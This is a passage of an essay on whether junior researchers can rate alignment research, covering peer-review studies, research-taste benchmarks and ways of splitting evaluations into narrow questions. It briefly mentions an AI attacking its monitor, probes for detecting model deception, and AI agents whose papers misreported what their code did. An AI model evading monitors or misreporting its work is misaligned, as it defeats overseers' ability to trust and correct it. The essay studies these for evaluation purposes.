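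Senior reviewers may also have more influence than the quality of their arguments justifies. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*. They randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. For the papers with both junior and senior reviewers, 242 in each condition, they checked whose initial score had been closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one.

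When names were visible, the decision was closest to a senior reviewer's score for 50% of papers and to a junior's for 25%. When names were hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The rest were ties between juniors and seniors. The difference between the conditions was statistically significant, but only modestly (p = 0.04). Juniors posted about as often with names visible (0.57 posts per paper on average) as with names hidden (0.58).

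Hiding names may not have removed all of the effect of status, since the meta-reviewers who made the decisions knew everyone's identity in both conditions. The result is a reason not to use final decisions to measure reviewers' accuracy, because seniors will appear more accurate if committees defer to them, even when their initial judgments are no better. An organiser who wants independent ratings from a mixed panel should collect them before any discussion and keep names hidden during it.

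### Other explanations for the missing advantage

Seniors could be better judges and still receive similar ratings for their reviews, one reason being that ratings partly depend on effort. Evaluators in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues gave higher scores to reviews padded with repetition, and juniors seem to put in more work. In a small trial of distributed review described in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014), reviewers reported spending from 45 minutes on three proposals to six hours on eight, and PhD students and postdocs took significantly longer than established faculty.

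However, Black found no link between time spent and review quality at the *BMJ* after accounting for other factors. If lack of time does hold seniors back, the results may not apply to a paid panel, because journal reviewers are usually unpaid and fit the work around their jobs. A senior alignment researcher paid for a full day per paper might do much better than the same person reviewing for a journal at night.

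Editors also stop inviting weak reviewers, which hides differences between juniors and seniors in general. If 80% of seniors and 50% of juniors could write an adequate review, and a journal tried everyone and kept only those who could, the remaining juniors and seniors would look equally good, although a new junior would still be much more likely to fail. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* drops reviewers who regularly get low ratings, and none of the reviewers in Callaham and Tercier's study were new to the journal. NeurIPS has warned its lowest-rated reviewers that they may not be invited again. At ALMA, applicants choose which team member will review, and they may pick their most capable student. The evidence therefore supports using juniors who have already shown that they can review, but not juniors picked at random.

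Juniors may also get easier papers. An editor might send a technically difficult or controversial manuscript, which is harder to review well, to a well-known expert and a routine one to a postdoc. This could have happened at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where editors matched reviewers to manuscripts by topic, availability and past performance. It is less of a concern at ALMA, where software assigns the proposals. Ghostwriting could also hide a real gap between junior and senior reviewers.

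Not all of these problems favour juniors, because editors who know a reviewer's reputation may rate a famous professor's report too generously. In most of these studies, the raters could see who had written the review, or the researchers did not check whether they could. A fairer test would have juniors and seniors review the same papers, with the same time and pay, and have the reviews rated by people who do not know who wrote them.

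### Review quality and the judgment of importance

Even that test would not show whether juniors can tell which research is important. Suppose a paper reports a new way to detect deception in a small language model. A careful PhD student might notice a missing baseline and a statistical error, and an editor would rightly rate that review highly. But the student might miss that the method depends on a feature larger models lack, in which case fixing both faults would not make the result useful.

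The NIPS 2016 data come closest to answering this question because reviewers scored novelty and potential impact separately. Invited and volunteer reviewers gave similar average scores on both, but they may still have favoured different papers. For example, if one reviewer gives five papers impact scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, both average 3 but rank the papers in opposite order. Shah and colleagues note that nobody knows the true ranking of the papers, so their analysis could not show which group was better at recognising important work.

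None of these studies compared reviewers' predictions with how the research turned out. Long experience may well help more with such predictions than with finding faults, since a senior researcher has seen many promising ideas succeed or fail. Studies of how helpful or thorough reviews are cannot test this.

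## Whether experience improves judgment of alignment research

Whether senior researchers are better at predicting which research will matter depends on what their experience could have taught them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting experts' errors, and Gary Klein for studying how skilled professionals make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the reliability of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback.

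Doctors and firefighters often work under these conditions. People who pick individual stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not, so their years of experience are a poor reason to trust their hunches. People can still learn from experience when outcomes are uncertain. A poker player sometimes loses with a good hand, but players who make good decisions win more often over thousands of hands.

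Some alignment research provides this kind of feedback. A researcher who thinks that different training data will make a model more honest can train the model and test it, perhaps within weeks. Someone who has done this fifty times has probably learned which plans tend to fail. But nobody has seen whether the method will still work on a far more capable system. Senior researchers have some indirect evidence, because they have watched methods developed on older models succeed or fail on newer ones. They have seen only a few such transitions, though, and researchers disagree about whether the next one will be similar.

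Senior researchers get regular feedback on whether colleagues like their ideas. This can teach them to predict what the field will approve of, which helps them judge research only if the field is right. A junior rater who agrees with senior experts may therefore have learned the field's preferences without learning which research works.

### Tacit knowledge and schools of thought

The best argument for relying on senior alignment researchers is that they have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot fully explain. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a researcher then at the Alignment Research Center observes that almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out research ideas and improves with practice.

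Baig and colleagues wrote instructions for an AI grader of research proposals, drawing partly on sessions in which experienced alignment researchers graded proposals together. These instructions suggest what people learn from experience. They tell the grader to mark down a proposal that skips over its hardest step or studies a type of failure nobody has evidence for, and to ask what a sceptic would do differently after seeing the result. A junior rater can read these rules in a minute, but needs experience to apply them. For example, someone who has never built a realistic test environment may not notice when building one is the hardest part of a project.

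The opposing argument is that alignment research is pre-paradigmatic, in Thomas Kuhn's sense that its researchers do not yet share problems, methods or standards of success. Suppose one senior researcher expects advanced AI systems to deceive their developers and favours work on containing them, while another expects training to produce honest systems and favours work on better training. Each has colleagues who share their assumptions and praise work based on them. After ten years, both may be confident and well known, although at least one has been wrong throughout. Their seniority would then reflect their time in the field and the school of thought they joined. Researchers who joined before large language models existed also spent some of that time studying quite different systems.

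The same essay gives reasons to doubt senior researchers' quick judgments, at least of people. Its author was told at a workshop in 2015 that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and later worked on at least five papers in a single year. Beth Barnes adds that an AI lab discussed firing her because people weren't excited about her work. She later led the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. Both stories come from people who succeeded, so they cannot show how often such judgments are wrong. Judging a person after a short conversation is also different from judging a written proposal.

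The two arguments lead to different predictions. If seniors have tacit knowledge, they should forecast experimental results better than juniors, and seniors from rival schools should often agree about which proposals are good. If seniority mainly reflects a school of thought, seniors should agree with others in their own school, but seniors from different schools should agree no more than juniors from different schools do. No published study has tested this in alignment research.

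### The TASTE experiment

The most direct evidence on how people judge alignment proposals comes from TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues released in August 2026. They began with 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute for projects in a four-month fellowship. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to infer questions that could have motivated these proposals. They added some questions of their own, kept 45 in total, and had the model write three new proposals for each. One of the resulting 135 proposals would test whether an AI system can attack its monitor more successfully after seeing records of their earlier interactions.

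Ten researchers from MATS and from Constellation, an AI safety research centre, rated the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers read the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, and scored each from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal before revising its scores.

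Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. This prevented them from counting it as independent agreement when one researcher had simply persuaded another. Agreement by chance would be 50%. For proposals written for the same question, the results were:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
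|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Only judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion agreed clearly more often than chance, at 68%. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 percentage points in either direction, and one researcher's preferences account for 30 of the comparisons.

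The discussions may have corrected mistakes. Baig and colleagues found that averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the improvement does not seem to come from combining two opinions. Researchers may instead have stayed confident mainly about the easier cases. If so, the filter selected easier proposals and did not improve anyone's judgment.

For the final benchmark, the team required the two scores in each pair to differ by at least two points and allowed comparisons between proposals written for different questions. Four proposals appeared in a large share of the 166 pairs this produced, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The estimate depends somewhat on which pairs the team removed, and it ranged from 70% to 82% when they chose those pairs at random instead.

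The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the benchmark's preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others scored close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models often favoured the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

The raters in Baig and colleagues' study had six months to four years of experience, which many fields would consider junior, though the paper describes them as experienced. The 77% therefore measures how often fairly junior alignment researchers agree with each other on clear cases. No senior group rated the same proposals, and the paper does not compare agreement by years of experience. Seniors might have agreed more often, or preferred different proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences,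 so a model could lose points just for disagreeing with that person.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small trial comparing their judgment with that of the fellowship's selection committee. They chose their two favorites from 40 proposals written by an earlier AI system and entered them anonymously. The committee ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Two proposals are too few to support a general conclusion, but the results show that two groups of judges can rate the same work very differently.

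### Disagreements that help could resolve

Some disagreements in TASTE came from mistakes that a little help could fix. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to summarise them and assign each of 129 disagreements to a main cause. The experiment did not test the remedies suggested below.

| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | A second reading |
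| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| They differed on how well it answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| One did not know about earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They made different empirical predictions | 23% | An experiment, where one is possible |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | An agreed weighting |
| Other | 19% | |

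The first four causes account for 37% of disagreements. A careful junior rater with a good search tool could avoid many of these disagreements without a senior expert's help. A senior researcher may know more of the earlier work, but they can misread a proposal as easily as anyone else.

Differing predictions and values account for another 44%. The predictions included how well a technique would generalise and how future AI systems would behave. Experience could help researchers predict generalisation if they have seen similar techniques tested, but it has given them little feedback on their predictions about future systems. The weight given to novelty depends partly on what the panel wants to fund or publish. Research experience would not settle that choice, but the organiser can make it in advance.

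These percentages are rough because a model assigned the causes and some disagreements have more than one. In one discussion, for example, a researcher defended a simple proposal to check whether attempts to bypass a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and cited earlier research in support of another proposal. She hadn't seen any papers on the subject, and she also valued a simple first step more than he did. Learning about the research softened her view, but she still ranked her favourite first.

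### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

People may agree more when they judge the arguments for a position rather than whether the position is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each defending a position in AI safety, philosophy, politics or decision theory (the study of rational choice). Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including whether its claims are correct, how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target.

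Three raters scored critiques of an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only about what she believes. Another critique is that the second premise is a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the mistaken first critique 0.9.

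To measure agreement, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their differences in writing and in seven or eight hours of meetings. They were supposed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues combined the separate scores into a measure of distance on which 0 means identical ratings. Before the discussion, each rater's scores were 0.081 to 0.127 from the group's final average, and afterward they were 0.058 to 0.069 from it. Only three large disagreements remained.

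The raters also came to agree closely on the strength of one critique, even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. A rater can therefore sometimes recognise a good argument from a rival school of thought. Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs.

Checking one's own work also helped. Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, reviewed most of her ratings of the 52 critiques before seeing other people's. This reduced her ratings' average distance from the group's eventual verdict from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI ratings to compare with, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. A junior rater may likewise do better with more time than their first answers suggest.

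The agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are correct. The raters were a small group of collaborators, and long discussion can spread a mistake through the group as well as correct individual ones. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have disagreed more about basic intuitions. The study also did not compare raters by seniority. Its results apply to arguments that have already been written down, while someone judging a research proposal also has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out.

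The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A follow-up, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate such arguments. Models trained on ratings that come mostly from one person may also learn that person's blind spots.

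### Rank and the prediction of results

Some researchers have instead compared people's predictions with experimental results. Baig and colleagues cite Wen, Si and colleagues' *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) as an example in AI research. The best evidence on the effect of seniority comes from social science. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked people to predict how hard participants would work at a task under 15 conditions, most of them financial or psychological incentives. They compared the predictions of 208 academic experts with those of PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample.

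Among the experts, academic rank, citations, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy. Experts as a group predicted the size of the results better than non-experts, but ranked the 15 conditions no better. A panel choosing between proposals needs the right order more than exact predictions.

The experts' average forecast was also more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Averaging works when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out. An organiser may therefore gain more by adding several competent juniors than by searching for the best expert. But averaging does not remove a mistake that all the raters share, such as a false assumption about future AI systems.

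In a larger study, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed forecasts for 100 research projects and found much the same about expertise. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the project's field did not help. Some people were consistently more accurate across studies, so past accuracy appears to be a better basis for choosing forecasters than job title. Measuring accuracy requires known outcomes, which alignment researchers have for experiments on current models but not for claims about future ones.

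Confidence was a less reliable guide to accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope found that it helped predict who would be accurate, but DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. The confidence filter in TASTE increased agreement, but nobody knows whether it also selected the better proposals.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, directly compared senior and junior judges of research ideas. They took 120 recent management papers and reduced each to its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, results and authors. Raters guessed which of four prestige tiers each paper's journal belonged to. The senior raters were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and the junior raters were 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

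Individual seniors averaged 36.2% accuracy and juniors 31.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Gong and colleagues took the majority vote and left out ties, the seniors were right on 41.6% of papers and the juniors on 40.8%. The juniors had about 21 votes per paper and the seniors about 3, but randomly chosen junior panels of the same size as the senior ones were about as accurate. None of career stage, confidence or familiarity with the topic predicted accuracy.

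If the test favoured either group, it was probably the seniors, since editors help decide what prestigious journals publish. Even so, they did only slightly better individually, and that advantage disappeared in the panels. The test did not measure whether the research was true or useful, because journal prestige is an imperfect guide to either.

Gong and colleagues also found some evidence of tacit knowledge. Eleven leading AI models averaged only 31.1% when given written criteria based on experts' judgments, while a much smaller model trained on 4,479 past examples reached 59.2%. The examples evidently contained patterns that the written criteria did not convey and most editors could not reliably apply on their own. These patterns could reflect good judgment or just the journals' tastes. Alignment research is a younger field without a comparable hierarchy of journals, so it offers fewer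 such examples, and its conventions may change sooner.

### Research judgment where success is measurable

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that gives participants problems with measurable results, so scoring doesn't depend on expert opinion. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Participants decide which experiments to run and how to interpret them. The same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments for everyone, so programming skill has little effect on the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single H100, a processor used for training AI.

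Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. A model's score is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs,

with both times measured to the same level of performance. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a result and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

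On these tasks, an AI system uses experiments more efficiently than the best of a few human experts. The weak results on TASTE are consistent with this because the tasks differ greatly. Participants in TasteVal can try an idea, see its score and adjust, which is close to the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe, while those in TASTE have to judge a proposal that nobody has carried out. TasteVal also gives participants the problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can tell which problems are worth solving.

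The experts still had one clear advantage. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. A senior researcher could teach junior raters the habit of checking for chance variation, or an organiser could include it in written instructions.

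Jaffe and Sherburn also made four of the tasks more like ordinary research by hiding the scores and how they were calculated, so participants had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts did not attempt this version. The size of the drop still suggests that good performance on measurable tasks may not carry over fully to alignment questions without a score.

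The experts' results are not broken down by seniority, but the same design could compare junior and senior alignment researchers. Both groups would choose experiments for the same problem, with the same coding help and computing budget, and the organiser would compare the results. For proposals too expensive to carry out in full, the organiser could ask both groups to predict the outcome of a smaller experiment and then run it.

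## Dividing an evaluation into parts that junior raters can judge

A junior rater who cannot judge a whole paper may still be able to answer narrower questions about it, such as whether a graph matches the reported numbers. An organiser can therefore break the evaluation into such questions and give each one to somebody who can answer it.

Ought, a research organisation, developed this idea around 2019 and called it factored evaluation. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains that people who ask experts an open-ended question can't easily check the outcome, which may take years to appear, or the experts' full reasoning. But they may be able to check one step of that reasoning, and if enough people each check a step, together they can cover the whole argument.

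### Turning claims into questions

The organiser starts by listing the paper's claims, including any it relies on without stating, and turns each into a question with a definite answer. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can carry out research that scientists have proposed, gives an example. One proposal originally asked for a method that beat its rivals on the "vast majority" of five test problems. The revised version asked for a substantial speedup on at least four of the five, and defined "substantial" as matching the rivals' final accuracy with at most half as many measurements. Somebody still had to decide that four was enough, but a rater can apply the revised version by reading the results, without having to judge what counts as a "vast majority".

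The next step is to sort the questions by what a rater needs to answer them. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) do this for ten common review criteria in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*. In their view, checking that a paper reports everything it should takes only effort. Checking technical correctness also takes expertise, familiarity with the topic and sometimes resources such as computing time. They argue that extra effort does not settle judgments of novelty and importance, because these depend partly on the reviewer's preferences and on which research the reviewer thinks is worth pursuing. This classification is the team's judgment, not an experimental result, and effort probably can settle novelty in clear cases, such as when a paper repeats a published result.

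Four groups of questions are enough for most panels. The first needs only a careful reading of the paper, the second requires rerunning the code, the third requires knowledge of earlier research, and the fourth is about how important the work is. Junior raters can answer most of the questions in the first two groups, while senior experts judge importance.

AI tools may help junior raters cover earlier research. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested AI reviewers on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions and found them strong at checking facts and covering the literature, but weaker at judging new methods and theoretical contributions. The team used an open-weight model from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

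Finally, the organiser combines the answers, for example by accepting only papers that pass every question or by taking a weighted average. The organiser can also give the answers to a senior expert, who makes the decision.

### A worked example: detecting deception

Suppose a paper reports that a probe can tell when a language model is deceiving its user. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The authors trained their probe on 2,000 honest and 2,000 deceptive answers, and it classified 95% of new answers correctly. They conclude that developers could use such probes to monitor advanced AI systems. An organiser could divide the evaluation like this:

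| Claim | Question | What it takes | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe is 95% accurate | Does the authors' code give this figure on answers kept out of training? | Rerunning code | A junior who can program |
| The "deceptive" answers are deceptive | In 50 random cases, had the model given the true answer when asked to be honest? | Reading the records | Two juniors, separately |
| The probe detects deception itself | Does it still work when honest and deceptive answers match in topic, length and instructions? | Choosing comparisons, then running them | A senior chooses, a junior runs |
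| It improves on earlier probes | Did the authors compare it with the best earlier method? | Knowing the literature | A junior with a search tool |
| It would help monitor advanced systems | Would it catch a more capable model that deceives without being told to? | Judging importance | A senior |

The third row shows that juniors may need a senior's help to check technical details. A junior who has never studied probes may not realise that the probe might be reacting to the instruction to lie. Once a senior suggests this, the junior could test it in an afternoon by running a routine comparison.

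The answers help the senior judge both whether the paper passes and what it shows. If the first two claims hold but the third fails, the authors may have built a good detector of instructions to lie, which is a real result but does not support their conclusion about monitoring. The senior should write down what each combination of answers would support before seeing any of them, so that liking the paper does not influence the rule.

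### Judging an argument one step at a time

The closest test of this approach with human raters used film reviews. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by listing smaller claims and supporting each with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

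Each judge saw a single step, such as one smaller claim with its quotations, without seeing the whole review, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When they judged the steps of the longer arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. This is useful if accepting bad research is worse than rejecting good research. However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. With a different rule for combining the estimates, the method accepted half of the true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones. Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), did not find the experiments very conclusive and could not find any later ones.

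Judging research is harder than judging claims about a film review, but junior raters would have an advantage over Ought's judges because they could read the whole paper. The experiment shows that people can sometimes catch a false claim from one weak step, and that the result depends heavily on how the organiser combines their answers.

### Detailed questions about replications

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divided technical work much more finely. In this benchmark, AI agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the team wrote a rubric that arranges requirements as a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The team split this into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail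 questions about whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's.

A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0. The score for each larger requirement is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each s is the score for one part and each w is its weight.

Starace and colleagues compared an AI judge's answers with those of human experts using F1, a measure that reflects both wrongly passing a requirement and wrongly failing one. The AI judge scored 0.83 overall, compared with 0.49 for random answers and 1 for a perfect judge. It did best at checking whether results matched (0.94) and worst at deciding from the code whether the agent had implemented something correctly (0.72). Human juniors may also find it difficult to judge an implementation from its code, though the study did not test any. If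 so, an organiser should have juniors run the code wherever possible instead of only reading it.

Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge needs fewer divisions. When they had the AI judge grade whole branches of the rubric at once, the cost fell to a tenth and the score for one submission barely changed, but in other cases the results were poor. A panel could begin with narrow questions and combine them as its juniors prove reliable.

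Writing good questions is expensive. Two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took many tens of hours per paper. The team also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. This part of the work therefore probably needs senior experts, and the approach saves their time only if they can reuse the questions:

papers needed to break even = senior hours spent writing questions / senior hours saved per paper.

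If the questions take 30 hours to write and save five hours per paper, the organiser recovers that time after six papers. Writing them could suit a lab whose AI system produces hundreds of similar experiments on deception probes, but a panel that reads one paper on each topic would lose time.

### Meeting a goal and doing good research

Lee and colleagues found a quicker way to write the questions. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and stated what a successful follow-up must achieve. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, turned these proposals and criteria into detailed instructions and rubrics. The scientists then corrected them, making 112 edits, or about 7.5 per follow-up.

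Nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each problem. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind one of those agents, graded all 135 papers. It judged that none met every condition and that 114 failed a separate honesty check, most often because the paper described something different from what the code did.

To test the grading, the team asked the scientists to read three of the AI-written papers on each problem without knowing which agent had written which. The scientists answered three questions, and the team split their answers into separate points. It then checked whether the rubrics covered each point and, if so, whether the grader agreed with the scientist:

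| Question for the scientist | Points made | Covered by the rubrics | Grader agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the set goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its main weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is its quality or impact close to the original paper's? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The percentages are averages across papers. Counting every point equally gives a worse result for quality and impact. The rubrics covered about 55 of the scientists' 73 points on these topics, and the grader agreed with the scientists on 35 of those, less than half of the 73.

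The perfect agreement in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks. No paper met all the conditions, so the scientists' 41 judgments may have been mostly negative. If so, a grader that failed every paper would have agreed with them almost as often. A better test would include papers that succeeded.

Narrow questions can miss a weakness that an expert notices. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how that research had motivated the new method. Two questions in the rubric dealt with this, and the grader answered both favourably because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but did not think they explained why the method took the form it did. A junior rater could easily make the same mistake by treating a long list of citations as evidence that the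 authors had built on earlier work.

These results apply best to commissioned alignment research, where a senior expert can set the goal in advance. They apply less well to a paper whose authors chose their own question, because the panel must also decide whether that question was worth asking.

### Flaws between the parts and missing questions

Some flaws are visible only to a rater who reads several parts of a paper together. In the deception example, the appendix might say that the authors tried a probe on each of the model's 40 layers and kept the one that did best on their evaluation data. The results section then reports 95% accuracy on that data. Each section looks fine on its own. Only a rater who reads both will notice that the authors chose the layer using the same data they used to measure accuracy, which makes the 95% figure too high.

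Ought's judges had a similar problem with a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations supporting the claim called the characters "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, as remarks elsewhere in the review suggested, but no short quotation made this clear. In the same way, short quotations from several papers may not reveal that the papers all depend on one untested assumption.

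The list may also leave out the question that matters, even if a rater answers all the others correctly. In the deception example, nobody asked whether a person could spot the lies just by reading the answers. If a person could, the probe would add little. Omissions are hard to notice for a rater who sees only one step. Ought examined nine false claims that its method had accepted and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight. A reporting checklist can catch omissions common to many papers, but it is less likely to catch one specific to a particular argument.

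An organiser can reduce both problems by having one person read the whole paper before seeing anyone else's answers. Ending each junior's list with an open question about what it left out also helps. Neither guarantees that someone will spot the flaw, and the person who reads the whole paper needs enough experience to know what is missing.

### Combining the answers

If a paper must pass every question, small error rates compound. Suppose raters answer 20 questions about a sound paper, each correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the paper passes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reduce this risk, the organiser can have several people answer each question, or require a pass only on the few claims that the conclusion depends on.

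A rater can answer individual questions consistently and still reach inconsistent verdicts. Lee and colleagues had two AI models grade the same 52 papers four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all four times on 93% to 95% of questions, compared with 88% to 90% for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus gave the same overall grade all four times to only 58% of papers, compared with 87% for Astra. Apparently, the answers Opus changed were more often ones that decided the grade. A panel should therefore test the reliability of its final verdicts as well as its individual answers.

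With a weighted average, the weights can decide the result. Suppose that the deception paper passes the first two questions, on accuracy and the deceptive examples, and fails the next two, on other explanations and earlier methods. If the first two count 3 each and the others 1 each, the paper scores 75%. If the organiser reverses the weights, it scores 25%, although no rater has changed an answer. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". Wang and colleagues note that peer review has no standard rule for combining judgments on separate criteria into a decision. Setting the weights involves much of the senior judgment, so a senior expert should set them openly and show how the verdict changes under other reasonable weights.

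In one special case, an exact rule for combining answers exists. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may not know what illness a patient has, for example, but can say that it isn't heart disease. For each question, the organiser picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that area whether it is correct. If the specialist rules it out, the organiser checks whether the AI system avoided that option too. For questions with K options, the system's estimated accuracy is

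accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2),

where q is the share of ruled-out options that the system avoided. With four options and a q of 0.9, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. To make this estimate as precise as one from full answers, the organiser would need nearly four times as many questions.

The method measures a system's accuracy over many questions, so a panel cannot use it to judge a single paper. It also requires a complete list of options with exactly one correct answer. Alignment researchers rarely have such a list, since the true explanation for a result may be one that nobody has proposed. A panel can still borrow the idea of asking each specialist to rule out the explanation they know best. For the deception probe, someone who studies role-play in language models could test whether the model was only acting a part.

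### Halo effects

Separate questions are less useful if one rater answers them all from a general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, an unsigned analysis of data from the MATS programme, looked for this effect in mentors' ratings of fellows. The mentors rated technical skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. In four cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, a single underlying factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 25% if the four ratings were unrelated.

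The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, but the data do not prove it. People who know more about AI safety may also do better research, in which case even accurate ratings would be correlated. A second factor accounted for another 21% to 23%, so the ratings were not completely redundant. The mentors were also judging people they had worked with for months, and raters may find it easier to separate the strengths and weaknesses of a paper than those of a person.

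An organiser could test for a halo effect by having some raters answer every question about a paper and others answer only one. If answers correlate more strongly when they come from the same person, general impressions are probably influencing them. Assigning each question to a different junior would then help, since a rater who has just admired the paper's experiments would not also be judging its novelty. But this would also make flaws that span several parts harder to see, so the panel would have even more need for someone to read the whole paper.

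## Selecting and mentoring junior raters

Conferences and journals usually choose reviewers by their publications, reviewing record or personal recommendations, and most students have little of any of these. The organiser of an evaluation can instead give junior candidates a trial task and accept those who do it well. The machine learning conference ICML ran the most thorough test of this approach in 2020, when it recruited 52 novice reviewers through trial reviews and gave them extra guidance.

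### The ICML 2020 experiment

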